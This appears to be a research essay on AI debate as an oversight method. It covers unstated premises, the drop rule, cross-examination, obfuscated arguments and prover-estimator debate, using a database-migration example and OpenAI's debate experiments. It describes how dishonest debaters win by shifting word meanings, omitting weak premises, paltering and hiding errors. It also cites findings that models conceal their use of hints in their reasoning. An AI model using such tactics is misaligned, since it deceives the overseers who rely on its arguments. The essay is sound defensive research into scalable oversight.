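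The best argument for the inclusive reading is that ordinary conversation works this way. *The Dialogical Force of Implicit Premises* (Macagno and Damele, 2013) describes taking a premise for granted as a move in a dialogue that commits the listener to the premise unless the listener challenges it. But the speaker must have reason to think the listener can work out the premise and accept it. The paper's example of a failure is "Our intervention is not a *çatışma*. We have not intervened." Someone who doesn't know the Turkish word can't tell what the speaker is taking for granted, so the argument fails. A critic that knows databases well could have worked out the version premise, so the proposer could reasonably say that the critic had a chance to challenge it.

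Macagno and Damele's main example shows how a speaker can abuse an unstated premise. In June 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that American operations in Libya were not "hostilities", and gave as one reason that they involved no ground troops. The unstated premise was a definition on which hostilities require ground troops. Congress had no reason to accept that definition but couldn't easily refute it, because the relevant law didn't define the word. Macagno and Damele think the argument was effective because leaving the definition unstated shifted the burden of proof to Congress.

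Under the inclusive reading, where an unchallenged premise is conceded even if it was never stated, debate training would reward proposers for leaving premises out. A proposer that writes "assuming version 11 or later" gives the critic something to attack. If it omits those words and the critic doesn't notice, the judge grants the premise anyway. Over many games, the proposer would learn to omit the premises most likely to be refuted, whereas Aristotle's speaker omitted the ones everybody already accepted. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because shorter arguments with hidden weaknesses would win more often.

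Treating silence as evidence instead of as a strict concession makes the inclusive reading less dangerous, but only if the judge gives an unstated premise its own likelihood ratio. Suppose the judge's only doubt about C2 concerns the version, and the critic stays silent 60% of the time when the server runs version 11 or later. If the server runs version 10, the critic thinks about versions with probability g and always objects when it does. Otherwise it behaves as if C2 were true. Then

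likelihood ratio = 0.6 / (0.6 × (1 − g)) = 1 / (1 − g)

The multiplier of 6 that the judge used earlier corresponds to g = 5/6, which describes a critic that nearly always thinks about versions. With g = 1/5 the multiplier is only 1.25, so the critic's silence raises the probability of C2 from 0.7 to 0.74, not 0.93. A developer who measures the multiplier on stated claims will overestimate it for unstated premises, because a critic has to think of an unstated premise before it can decide whether to object.

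On the conditional reading, the verdict is "yes, if the server runs version 11 or later". The overseer types one command, sees that the server runs version 10, and doesn't run the migration. This is the best of the three results for someone who intends to act on the answer, but it works only if somebody wrote down the condition. If nobody thought about versions, the ledger keeper could only write "C2, provided that whatever it needs is true", which a judge can't use.

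The conditional reading can still reward a vague proposer during training if a conditional "yes" counts as a win. The proposer could rely on premises that are probably false and leave the overseer to find out. To prevent this, the developer should check the condition before assigning the reward, and count the answer as wrong if the condition fails. A version number is easy to check, but the premise about long-running queries is harder because it depends on what other people will be doing when the migration starts.

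### When somebody notices too late

The new-argument ban makes unstated premises harder to expose, and it gives the most protection to those the proposer has hidden best. Suppose the critic has a 20% chance of thinking about versions in turn 2 and, if it doesn't, a 40% chance of thinking of them by turn 4, after reading the proposer's reply. The ban cuts its chance of raising the problem from 52% to 20%. For a stated claim whose flaw the critic has an 80% chance of spotting in turn 2, the ban cuts the chance of raising the flaw only from 88% to 80%.

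Suppose the critic writes in turn 4, "This server runs version 10, so PostgreSQL will rewrite the table." Someone could argue for excluding this as a new argument because C2 had been in the debate since turn 1, and the critic had the same files in turn 2, when its reply was due. They could add that the proposer has no turn left to respond, and that if judges accept "I only just noticed" as an excuse, every critic will use it.

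There is also a good case for treating the remark as an answer. C2 is true, and the critic disputes only that it applies to this server, which the proposer never said. The time allowed for a reply starts when a claim enters the debate, so it can't have run out for a claim that was never stated. Excluding the remark would also reward the proposer for leaving out the one sentence that might have drawn the critic's attention to versions. The case is stronger if in turn 3 the proposer quoted a passage from the PostgreSQL documentation that mentions version 11, because the critic is then responding to something new.

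The three readings lead to different rulings. On the inclusive reading, the critic conceded the version premise in turn 2 and can't take it back. On the literal reading, the premise is still open, but the objection to it may be late. If the judge has already recorded C2 as conditional on the version, the critic is only reporting whether the condition holds, so the judge can admit the report without counting it as a new argument. During training, a developer who considers both sides at fault could discard the game, so that neither the slow critic nor the vague proposer gets a reward.

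The proposer may be the one who states the premise late, for example by writing in turn 3, "C2 holds from version 11, and this server runs version 12." The proposer can call this a clarification, since its argument depended on the premise all along and the judge now understands the argument better. If the judge penalizes it for stating the premise, it will keep quiet next time. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) describes work on formal dialogue systems that gives participants ways to fill in incomplete arguments and aims to handle the misunderstandings they cause.

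The critic can reply that it chose to object to the rollback script in turn 2 based on the case as it then stood. If the proposer had mentioned versions, the critic might have asked which one the server runs. A proposer allowed to add premises later could withhold its weakest one until the critic had committed to attacking something else.

Both sides have a point, because the proposer's sentence narrows the original claim and also adds a new one. The narrowing, "C2 holds from version 11", helps the critic, so the judge should allow it at any time. "This server runs version 12" is a new factual claim. The ledger should list it as made in turn 3, with a reply due in turn 4, and the proposer should get no credit for the critic's earlier silence about it.

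### An iceberg and a shifting word

Sometimes the unstated premise is that a word keeps the same meaning throughout an argument. In the physics debates at OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters could win by changing a word's meaning partway through. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

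A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. Air weighs almost nothing, so losing it hardly changes how much water the iceberg displaces in total, and the tub doesn't overflow. But more of the ice is now under water, because water has replaced the air that used to help hold it up. "Displacement" can mean either the total or only the part due to the ice:

| Meaning of "displacement" | Does it increase? | If it did, would the water spill over? |
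|---|---|---|
| Water displaced by the ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Water displaced by the ice and the air together | No | Yes |

If the honest debater denies that displacement increases, the dishonest one says it meant displacement by the ice alone. If the honest debater denies that the water would spill over, the dishonest one says it meant total displacement. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

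The drop rule makes the trick more effective. Under the 2020 rules, the debate can pursue only one objection at a time. Suppose the honest debater contests the claim that displacement increases, and the dishonest debater successfully defends it using the meaning that makes it true. The honest debater has not answered the step from "displacement increases" to "the water spills over", so a judge who follows the drop rule accepts it, although it is plausible only with the other meaning. The dishonest debater then wins, even though the two claims are never true under the same meaning.

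A judge could avoid this by crediting the unanswered step only with the meaning the debater used when defending the claim. The step would then read, "More of the ice is under water, so the water spills over", and a judge might see that this doesn't follow. In the experiments, honest debaters tried to make roughly this point by saying that the other side had earlier implied that the total increased but was now defending only the increase due to the ice. Barnes and colleagues report that this might work sometimes but didn't seem reliable. The explanation has to fit into very few characters, and the judge has to keep both meanings in mind to follow it.

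Honest debaters are ambiguous too, so the judge can't rule against a debater just for being ambiguous. If a phrase has only two possible meanings, asking which one the debater intended is enough. But "the displacement due to the iceberg" might refer to volume or to weight, to water or to air, and "weight" had two meanings that differed slightly in this problem. When a phrase has more possible meanings than the debaters have room to rule out, the dishonest debater will still have at least two to choose from. Barnes and colleagues consider displacement a fairly easy concept and expect ambiguity to be much worse with unfamiliar ones.

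The same thing can happen with simple arithmetic. In the team's example, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and that two of them are "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, the second claim is true, because 5 and 7 are prime. But if the other half of the count covers the numbers up to 5, the debater has counted 5 twice. If the range starts after 5, nothing is counted twice, but the second claim is false. A ledger that records "two primes between 5 and 10" as dropped should therefore also record whether the debater meant to include 5. The team's remedy was cross-examination, which makes a debater commit to a meaning before it knows which part of the argument the opponent will attack.

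### When every stated claim is true

A dishonest debater can also mislead without changing the meaning of any word. Barnes and colleagues noticed that a dishonest argument often divides the problem up in the wrong way, then makes claims that are individually true but lead to the wrong answer. The migration argument does this if the server runs PostgreSQL 10. The migration does add one column with a constant default, and the current version of PostgreSQL does add such a column without rewriting the table, so the critic could check each sentence and find nothing to deny.

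Paltering is psychologists' term for the strategic use of true statements to create a false impression. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models select and frame facts when they have a goal, draws on psychological research about it. People and models trying to persuade someone seem to mix misleading statements with false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, or 1.4%. The true figure may be higher because, according to the paper, misleading statements are especially hard to identify. Those persuaders were also talking directly to the person they wanted to convince, whereas a proposer facing a critic that catches false statements would have more reason to rely on true ones.

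In the early structured debates, an honest debater could do little about a misleading argument made up of true claims, because it had to contest one of those claims. Barnes and Christiano describe a remedy in which each round includes an extra question that the debaters can choose to pursue: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The honest debater can then argue that the opponent's claims don't support the answer, rather than having to deny a true claim.

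In the migration ledger, this would be a fourth claim, C4: "C1, C2 and C3 together show that the migration can run without downtime." The proposer had relied on this step without stating it, so the critic had no claim to attack. Once C4 is stated, the critic can contest it without calling C2 false, by saying that C2 holds only from version 11 and this server runs version 10. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version.

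Barnes and Christiano made another change that helps with unstated premises. Their debaters argue about which answer to a question is better, not whether a statement is true. They give the example "The King of France is bald", which seems neither true nor false because France has no king. Someone who denies the sentence may seem to accept that there is a king with a full head of hair. If the question is whether PostgreSQL adds such a column without rewriting the table, the proposer might answer "yes" and the critic "only from version 11". The judge can prefer the critic's answer without deciding whether "yes" was strictly false.

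Adding C4 creates a new problem for the drop rule. If the critic attacks only the rollback script, it leaves C4 unanswered. A strict judge would then treat it as established that the three claims support the answer, and so accept every unstated premise at once. This is the same result as the inclusive reading, even though C4 was added to let the critic challenge such premises. C4 should therefore be exempt from the strict rule. Under the weighted rule, it needs its own low multiplier, because the critic's silence about C4 is evidence only against gaps the critic would have noticed.

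The judge may also find C4 harder to assess than the other claims. Debate is meant to narrow a dispute to something small, but C4 is about the whole argument. If the critic can name the gap, the dispute narrows quickly to one server's version. If the critic can say only that the proposer took the wrong approach, the judge has to compare two views of the whole problem. A debate about C4 will also contain new claims, and someone can always ask whether those support the debater's conclusion.

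Barnes and colleagues thought honest debaters did worse when they could only attack a compelling dishonest case than when they presented their own. This was one reason they had both sides make an argument in every round. In the migration debate, the critic could open with its own account: the server runs version 10, which rewrites the table to add the column, and users can't use the table until the rewrite finishes. The judge would then see the word "version" in turn 2 even if the critic never objected to C2. But the critic has to know that the version matters, and it may not if it is a copy of the proposer and assumes every server is up to date.

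## Can a model be made to state its premises?

The simplest way to find out whether the proposer is assuming a recent version of PostgreSQL is to ask. But if the critic asks during the debate, the proposer can anticipate the attack and choose whichever answer suits it. OpenAI's debate team ran into this problem with the word "displacement", so it questioned a copy of the debater that hadn't seen the rest of the debate.

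### Questioning a saved copy

Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues describe, cross-examination has four steps:

1. When a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater as it was just after writing.
2. Later, the opponent writes a question about the statement, using at most 200 characters.
3. The saved copy answers, also in at most 200 characters. It doesn't know how the debate went on, so it can't tell which part of the argument is under attack.
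4. The opponent can repeat the question, perhaps ten times, and show the judge one of the answers in place of an argument of its own.

The judge sees only what a debater chooses to quote, so the questioning takes up very little of the judge's time. Barnes told Filan, the host of AXRP, that under the rule a statement in effect means whatever its author would have said it meant if asked immediately.

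A debater who relies on a double meaning now has to choose one meaning without knowing which will help. Barnes and colleagues work through three cases in the iceberg example, and the same three arise if the critic in the migration debate asks which PostgreSQL versions C2 covers.

| Saved copy's answer | Iceberg debate | Migration debate |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning | "Only the ice." The opponent replies that the ice can displace more water without the tub overflowing. | "Version 11 and later." The critic replies that this server runs version 10. |
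| The other meaning | "The ice and the air." The opponent replies that the air escapes instead of sinking lower. | "Every version." The critic replies that C2 is false. |
| No clear answer | The opponent rephrases the question, then quotes the evasion to the judge. | The critic does the same, and the proposer can't rely on the version later. |

Answering at random doesn't help the dishonest debater either. If the copy tosses a coin to choose between two meanings, the chance that ten answers all agree is 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2%, so the opponent will almost certainly have a contradiction to quote.

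Repeated questions can also trap an honest debater. If it misreads a question 5% of the time, asking ten times will produce at least one wrong answer 40% of the time, and the opponent may show the judge only that one. A commenter on the OpenAI team's post raised a similar worry about questions so obscure that an honest debater and its teammate would answer them differently. Showing the judge a tally of all ten answers would deal with occasional slips.

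Cross-examination also helps distinguish late clarifications from changes to a claim. Suppose the proposer says in turn 3 that it meant C2 to cover only version 11 and later. The critic can ask the copy of the proposer from turn 1 which versions C2 covers. If the copy gives the same limit, the proposer is clarifying its claim, and if it answers "every version", the proposer has changed it.

The proposer can also use the method, by asking the critic's copy from turn 2 whether it accepts C2. If the copy says yes, the judge can treat the dropped claim as conceded, and if it says "I don't know", the judge should give the silence no weight. Barnes and colleagues mention that debaters can build up a pool of claims both accept in this way. A critic rewarded only for winning would presumably always say it didn't know, so the problem of how to reward concessions remains.

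Cross-examination can't reveal a premise that nobody thinks to ask about. The critic can ask about versions only if it has thought of them. It could ask a more open question, such as "What must be true of this server for C2 to support your answer?" That may work if the proposer has thought about versions and left them out. But a proposer that never considered them will give a sincere answer that doesn't mention them, and ten copies of it may all give the same answer.

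### A stronger game that may never settle

In theory, cross-examination greatly extends what debate can settle. Debate without it can settle problems in PSPACE, and Barnes and colleagues show that cross-examining saved copies of the debaters extends this to NEXP.

Their illustration is a computation of 2^n steps that uses too much memory to write out in the transcript. The dishonest debater gives a false final result and defends it by describing the memory at the halfway point so vaguely that many exact states would fit. Some of those states follow from the start of the computation and others lead to the false result, but none does both. Whichever half the honest debater attacks, the dishonest one says it meant a state that makes that half correct.

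With saved copies, the honest debater can ask about one bit of memory at a time. The copy has no information about which half is being challenged, so its answers have to describe a single state. At least one half must then contain an error. The honest debater picks a half that does and repeats the process. After n halvings, the dispute concerns a single step that involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater changes one of those bits to make the step look correct, the honest debater quotes the saved copy's answer.

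The copy here acts like the second of two provers who can't consult each other, as in the older result for NEXP. Like the PSPACE result, the proof assumes unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the debaters are copies who each know everything the other knows. The honest debater needs this knowledge to predict what the saved copy will say and choose the right half.

That assumption may make training unstable. A dishonest debater does best when its answers match those of its saved copy but can't be predicted by its opponent, another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Teammates can't secretly agree on a move. If they can predict that they will both choose rock, so can the other team, which will choose paper. If they choose at random,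 they match only a third of the time. Barnes and colleagues think the cross-examination game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the players use, at least one would do better by switching. They also think that models trained on the game might behave strangely.

People can't be copied, so experiments with human debaters need a substitute. In one version, a teammate who has read the debate only up to the original statement answers the question. Barnes and Christiano say this encourages debaters to leave clear notes about what they mean.

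### Asking what the question means

Sometimes the question itself is unclear. The physics problems in OpenAI's experiments often left it uncertain which simplifications to make, and Barnes and Christiano didn't want the debates to turn into arguments about definitions. They added a question-definer, a person either debater can ask what the original question means and whose answer is final.

The question-definer sees the queries about wording but not the debate, so they can't tell which side an answer will help. They may read other problems from the same set to learn what its author usually assumes, but not the solution to the disputed problem. They should know about as much physics as the judge.

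For the migration, the obvious question is whether "without downtime" allows a two-second pause while PostgreSQL locks the table. The person who needs the migration could answer that as the question-definer, provided they hadn't read the debate. Neither debater could then win by using its own definition of downtime. But the question-definer can't say what the proposer meant by C2 or what it assumed about the server.

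### Listing premises

Another remedy is to credit a claim for going unanswered only if the proposer lists its premises. The ledger entry for C2 might then include "requires version 11 or later".

People seem to object more readily to claims that are stated than to claims that are only implied. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes a study of Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Voters mostly didn't object when a slogan implied that the left would introduce property taxes, but they objected at once to pilot versions that stated it outright.

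The rule also gives an honest proposer a reason to be explicit. In the earlier calculation, a critic with a 1/5 chance of thinking about versions raised the probability of C2 from 0.70 to only 0.74 by staying silent. If seeing the premise on the list raises that chance to 5/6, silence raises the probability to 0.93. If the proposer leaves the premise out, it gets no credit for silence and the probability stays at 0.70. So a proposer that knows the server runs version 12 should list the premise, while one that knows it runs version 10 would rather leave it out. Judges who notice that a premise is missing could come to treat its absence as a bad sign.

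The hard part is noticing which premises need to be stated. Barnes told Filan that before the team thought of using saved copies, she had considered making debaters write down every claim they might need and then argue only by citing that list. She gave up the idea as intractable because an opponent can always find a question the list doesn't answer.

Software can check, in a narrow sense, whether a list of premises is complete. Pastor and Oostdijk count an argument as fully reconstructed when the stated and supplied premises together logically entail the conclusion. But an argument passes that test even if the only premise supplied is "if C1 and C2 are true, the migration can run without downtime". To rule out such empty additions, they also require annotators to identify the argument's pattern of reasoning, such as an appeal to authority. In the migration debate, the pattern is to apply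 a general rule to a particular case, which at least suggests asking whether the rule covers this server.

Even an informative list is never complete, because each premise has premises of its own. "The server runs version 11 or later" assumes that whoever checked the version was connected to the right server, and that the migration will run on the same one. If every claim needs three premises and each premise needs three more, three levels of premises add up to 39 entries per claim, or 15,600 for an answer with four hundred claims.

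The list therefore needs a stopping point. A fixed depth is easy to enforce, but the proposer can hide its weakest premise one level below the limit. It seems better to stop at premises that the judge can settle with one check or that the critic has expressly accepted. The critic could give up a few points to demand the premises behind a listed one, as with extra rounds. Wherever the list stops, premises below that point shouldn't earn credit just because the critic didn't challenge them.

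### Can models find the gaps?

Writing such lists by hand would take far too long, so a model would have to do it. Recent work on enthymemes gives some idea of how well a model would do.

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 3,175 arguments, about half of them written by AI, and found that around 41% of the premises were implicit. It also tested several models on turning arguments into lists of premises that logically entail the conclusion. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, succeeded 80.8% of the time, and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b succeeded 40.8% of the time.

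Systems that send failed attempts back for correction reached 100% validity, but a valid argument can still lack an essential premise. An older system of this kind, designed for reviews of scientific papers, always produced valid reconstructions, but Ryu and colleagues found that 20% of them lacked an essential premise and 48% contained unnecessary ones. A ledger built this way would omit some essential premises and include many unnecessary ones.

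Two studies by Xuyao Feng and Anthony Hunter look at whether the premises a model supplies connect an argument's stated premise to its claim. In the first, *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), DeepSeek v3.2 was given a premise and a claim and wrote up to three steps between them. Other software then translated everything into logic and tried to prove the claim. On one set of arguments, it succeeded 27.6% of the time with no added steps and 56.0% with three.

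The follow-up, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), used short argumentative texts to measure accuracy in judging whether one statement supported another, contradicted it or did neither. Accuracy rose from 42.6% without added premises to 55.5% with four, then fell slightly with a fifth. Random guessing would score about 33%.

Both experiments gave the model a lot of help. The first gave it the claim to reach, and the second also gave it the answer, "supports" or "contradicts". A critic has to find a gap before it can fill it. A premise that would complete an argument also needn't be true. In the first experiment, DeepSeek had to write two chains from each premise, one leading to the claim and one leading away from it. This is a useful exercise for a critic. If a critic had to write the most plausible chain from C2 to "the migration causes downtime",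 the chain might well include an old server.

It is also hard to say when a model has found the right premise. In Pastor and Oostdijk's collection of 1,482 political tweets, trained annotators often disagreed about whether a tweet contained an enthymeme. Their agreement was 0.516, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Supplying somebody else's premises risks creating a straw man, so the proposer should be able to reject a premise that the ledger keeper attributes to it.

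In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of whether models notice a gap. They removed or altered a condition in complete problems so that the answer was no longer determined. In one problem, a student answers all ten questions in a contest and scores 29, but the point values for each answer are no longer given. Models often made up these values and gave a definite answer.

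Another of their problems closely resembles the version premise. It defines [n] as the sum of the factors of n for whole numbers below 10, and requires the value of [11]. The definition doesn't cover 11, but the model in their example applied it anyway, much as someone might apply C2 to version 10. Problems of this type were especially difficult for models.

Responses earned 0 for silently inventing the missing information, 25 for stating an assumption, 50 for declining to answer, 75 for giving a conditional answer and 100 for asking. GPT-5, which is now over a year old, averaged 20 and still did better than the eight other models in that comparison. Training greatly raised or lowered scores. A version of Qwen3-8B scored 22.8 before reinforcement learning and 8.7 after training that rewarded only correct answers to complete problems. With rewards for exposing missing premises, it scored 51.7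 but lost about two percentage points on a standard test of school mathematics. Prompting the model trained only for correct answers to express uncertainty raised its score only to 9.6.

Tong and colleagues used the same categories for training and scoring, so the improvement may partly come from the model learning what scored well. Still, the result suggests that telling a model to "list your premises" will achieve little if training has taught it to fill gaps without saying so. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) gives examples in which older reasoning models wrote at great length about incomplete problems and then answered using an assumption of their own, while models without extended reasoning quickly pointed out that information was missing.

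### The premise a model used

So far, "premise" has meant something the argument needs. Anyone who understands the argument can look for such premises without knowing how the proposer came up with it. But the premises a model used are the considerations that led it to its answer, and these may be quite different from the ones its argument needs.

Suppose the migration files include the note "the team lead has already approved this". The proposer might say yes because of the note and then write C1, C2 and C3 to justify that answer. The argument doesn't need the note, so a complete list of its premises wouldn't include it. The version premise, which the argument does need, may not have affected the proposer's answer. Cross-examination wouldn't reveal any of this, because the copy could explain consistently what C2 means without saying why the proposer answered yes.

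A mismatch can be honest. Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest debater may reach a conclusion by intuition and then have to lay out a different argument that the judge can follow. An overseer who only wants to know whether the migration is safe can check that argument on its merits. But the note matters for the drop rule because the critic has read it too. If it makes the critic less inclined to look for problems, the critic's silence is weaker evidence than usual.

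A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, is one place to look for the premises it used. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes three properties of this reasoning. It is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and necessary if changing it would change the answer. Reasoning that cites C1 and C2 but omits the note could be sufficient without being complete. If the model would have said yes whatever it had written, the reasoning wasn't necessary either.

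Experimenters usually test for completeness by adding a hint (a suggested answer) to a question, keeping the cases in which the model adopts it, and checking whether the model mentions it. Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the reasoning models in that study acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

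Later work found large differences between models. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave misleading hints to 12 open-weight models. In the 10,506 cases where a model gave the answer the hint suggested, the study compared the model's private reasoning with the answer shown to the user. The two diverged in 55.4% of cases, ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, cites evidence that private reasoning may be more faithful than what users see, and that reasoning models are more faithful than models without extended reasoning.

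This is a reason to let the critic read the proposer's private reasoning as well as its speeches. If the proposer mentions the approval note there, the critic can ask about it. But if those mentions make the proposer lose debates, debate training would teach it to leave them out of its reasoning too.

The hint experiments also reveal little about a background assumption such as "servers are up to date". Experimenters can add or remove a hint and see what changes, but a general assumption isn't written anywhere in the prompt. A developer could instead give fresh copies of the proposer the same files with a different version number. If the copies recommend the migration on both version 10 and version 12, they aren't taking the version into account, whatever they write in their reasoning. This test would catch the problem even if the proposer never stated its assumption, but once again somebody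 has to think of varying the version first.

### When both debaters share the assumption

The critic is usually a copy of the proposer. This helps in cross-examination, because the critic can predict how the saved copy of the proposer will answer. But it is a serious weakness when a premise never occurred to the proposer, because the critic may miss it too.

No one seems to have directly measured how often two copies overlook the same premise. The results from Tong and colleagues are indirect evidence, since a model that fills a gap without saying so when answering a question may fill the same gap when reading someone else's answer. But a model may be more likely to notice the gap when told to look for faults than when asked to solve a problem.

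The damage depends on why the model misses the premise. Suppose a critic has a 20% chance of thinking about versions. If its lapses are random, ten critics working separately have an 89% chance that at least one will think of them (1 − 0.8^10). If instead the model always thinks of versions on one question in five and never on the rest, ten critics do no better than one. In that case, a developer who treated ten silent critics as ten independent checks would be badly misled.

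Shared assumptions also make a single critic's silence less informative. A developer might measure the critic's 20% chance on cases written by many different proposers. But if this proposer overlooked versions, a critic built from the same model might have only a 5% chance of thinking of them. Its silence then multiplies the odds of C2 by about 1.05, raising the probability from 0.70 to 0.71.

A critic from another developer may have different habits, although models trained on much the same text could still share the assumption. Another option is to give the critic a checklist based on past failures. For database migrations, it might include the software version, long-running queries and the size of the table. The critic would have to write down what it found for each item, so nobody would need to infer anything about the version from its silence. A checklist works best for routine jobs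 like migrations, where past failures already cover most of the possible mistakes.

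## What if the critic knows the answer is wrong but cannot find the flaw?

A critic may stay silent because it shares the proposer's assumptions and sees nothing wrong, or because it is certain the answer is wrong but has no particular claim to object to. Barnes and Christiano reported the second problem in December 2020. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they called an obfuscated argument. As far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they had been studying, and none of their earlier changes to the rules, including cross-examination, solved the problem.

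An obfuscated argument contains a few flawed steps among so many sound ones that a random search is unlikely to find them, and neither debater knows where they are. The drop rule handles such arguments badly. The critic has no reason to challenge one step over another, so nearly all of them go unanswered, and the judge credits every unanswered step.

### One false claim in a thousand

Barnes and Christiano show how this works using formal logic. The statement "A ⇒ F" means "if A is true, then F is true", and it is false only when A is true and F is false.

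Suppose the proposer has to defend F, which both debaters know is false. It picks some other statement A that both consider 50% likely, and makes two claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

If A is true, claim 2 is false, because F is false. If A is false, claim 1 is false and claim 2 is true. So exactly one of the two claims is false, but a critic who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which.

The proposer can defend each claim by splitting it again, using two more statements, B and C, that are also 50% likely:

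- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Again, exactly one of the four is false:

| If A is | and | the false claim is |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | 2.1 |
| True | C is false | 2.2 |
| False | B is true | 1.1 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 |

Claims 1.1 and 1.2 are both true whenever A is true, so splitting a true claim never creates a new error. Defending A with the simpler pair "B" and "B ⇒ A" could create one, because B might be false even when A is true. The critic would then have a second false claim to find.

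After d rounds of splitting, there are 2^d claims, and only one is false. At depth 10 there are 1,024 claims, so a random check has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one. The critic in the prime-counting debate always knew which half to pick, but here it has to guess correctly ten times in a row.

A judge who treats the critic's silence as evidence instead of proof also goes wrong. Each of the 1,024 claims has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true. If the judge treats the claims as independent and multiplies the odds of each by 6 because the critic didn't answer it, the whole argument seems 85% likely to be sound. The right multiplier is 1, because the critic is as likely to pass over the false claim as any other. With that multiplier the judge would still get 37%, when the true figure is zero because one of the claims is false.

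The remaining mistake is to assume that the claims are independent. Barnes and Christiano's partial remedy was to let a debater's probability for one claim depend on the answers to earlier ones. The critic could then say that A is 50% likely and that, if A is true, "A ⇒ F" has no chance of being true, so the two claims can't both be true. But the proposer will deny this, and whichever of the 1,024 claims the judge checks will almost certainly be true.

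### A number nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano also give an example in which the critic has excellent reason to be certain. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has factors other than 1 and itself.

In a slightly tidied version of the example, the proposer says that a large composite number has no factors other than 1 and itself. Any composite number has a factor greater than 1 and no bigger than its square root, so the proposer picks a number X and claims that there is no such factor below X, and none from X up to the square root. One of these claims must be false. If the critic could always tell which, it could keep halving the range and would find a factor after about a thousand rounds. RSA encryption is secure only if finding a factor of a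 number this large is infeasible.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this argument would fool a judge. The honest debater, whose case is a proof that the quick test works, could explain that an error in that proof would be much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number. The judge could then count the lack of a known error as evidence for the proof, but give the claims about factors no credit for going unrefuted.

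### Honest arguments can look the same

The physics arguments contained no such clue. Barnes and Christiano describe a general recipe for building such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right and is about 50% likely if its answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then defends the subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, it is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to prove anything.

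Distrusting any long argument in which every step has to hold would also mean distrusting honest arguments, because those made about the same problems were also long, and an error in any of many steps could have undermined them. Two of these honest arguments had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. To favour the honest side on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

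Whether a complicated argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one debater say it is very unlikely to contain a flaw and the other say it probably contains one somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

A commenter on their post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the argument was of this suspicious kind. But the honest debater may have no reason that the judge can check. It may only have a feeling, from solving a lot of physics problems, that this approach makes things messy.

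Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only when checking steps at random would expose a flaw. That is possible if the argument is short or robust, meaning that it would take many errors to make the conclusion wrong. Suppose a judge has time to check six claims out of four hundred. If a single false claim makes the answer wrong, six random checks will find it 1.5% of the time. If the answer is wrong only when a quarter of the claims are false, six checks will find a false one about 82% of the time.

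### Estimating instead of objecting

Much of the theoretical work since then has tried to make use of robust arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, replace the critic with an estimator, whose only job is to say how likely things are:

1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
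2. The proposer breaks the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the answers to earlier ones.
4. The proposer picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
5. The debate continues on that subclaim. At the lowest level, human judgment settles the matter.

In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. If the two differ, the proposer gains points if it predicted the direction of the error and loses points if it predicted the opposite. The number of points at stake increases each round, so a proposer that has been truthful throughout can recover its earlier losses when the estimator's probabilities finally conflict with each other or with the human judge's verdict.

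The estimator can defeat the argument for F without finding the false claim. It gives F a probability of zero and A a probability of 50%. The protocol then draws "true" or "false" for A with equal probability. The estimator gives "A ⇒ F" a probability of zero if the answer is "true" and one if it is "false". Either way, one of the two claims fails, which is consistent with F having a probability of zero. The proposer can continue the debate on A only by betting that 50% is too high or too low, and it gains nothing on average because it has no more information about A than the estimator does.

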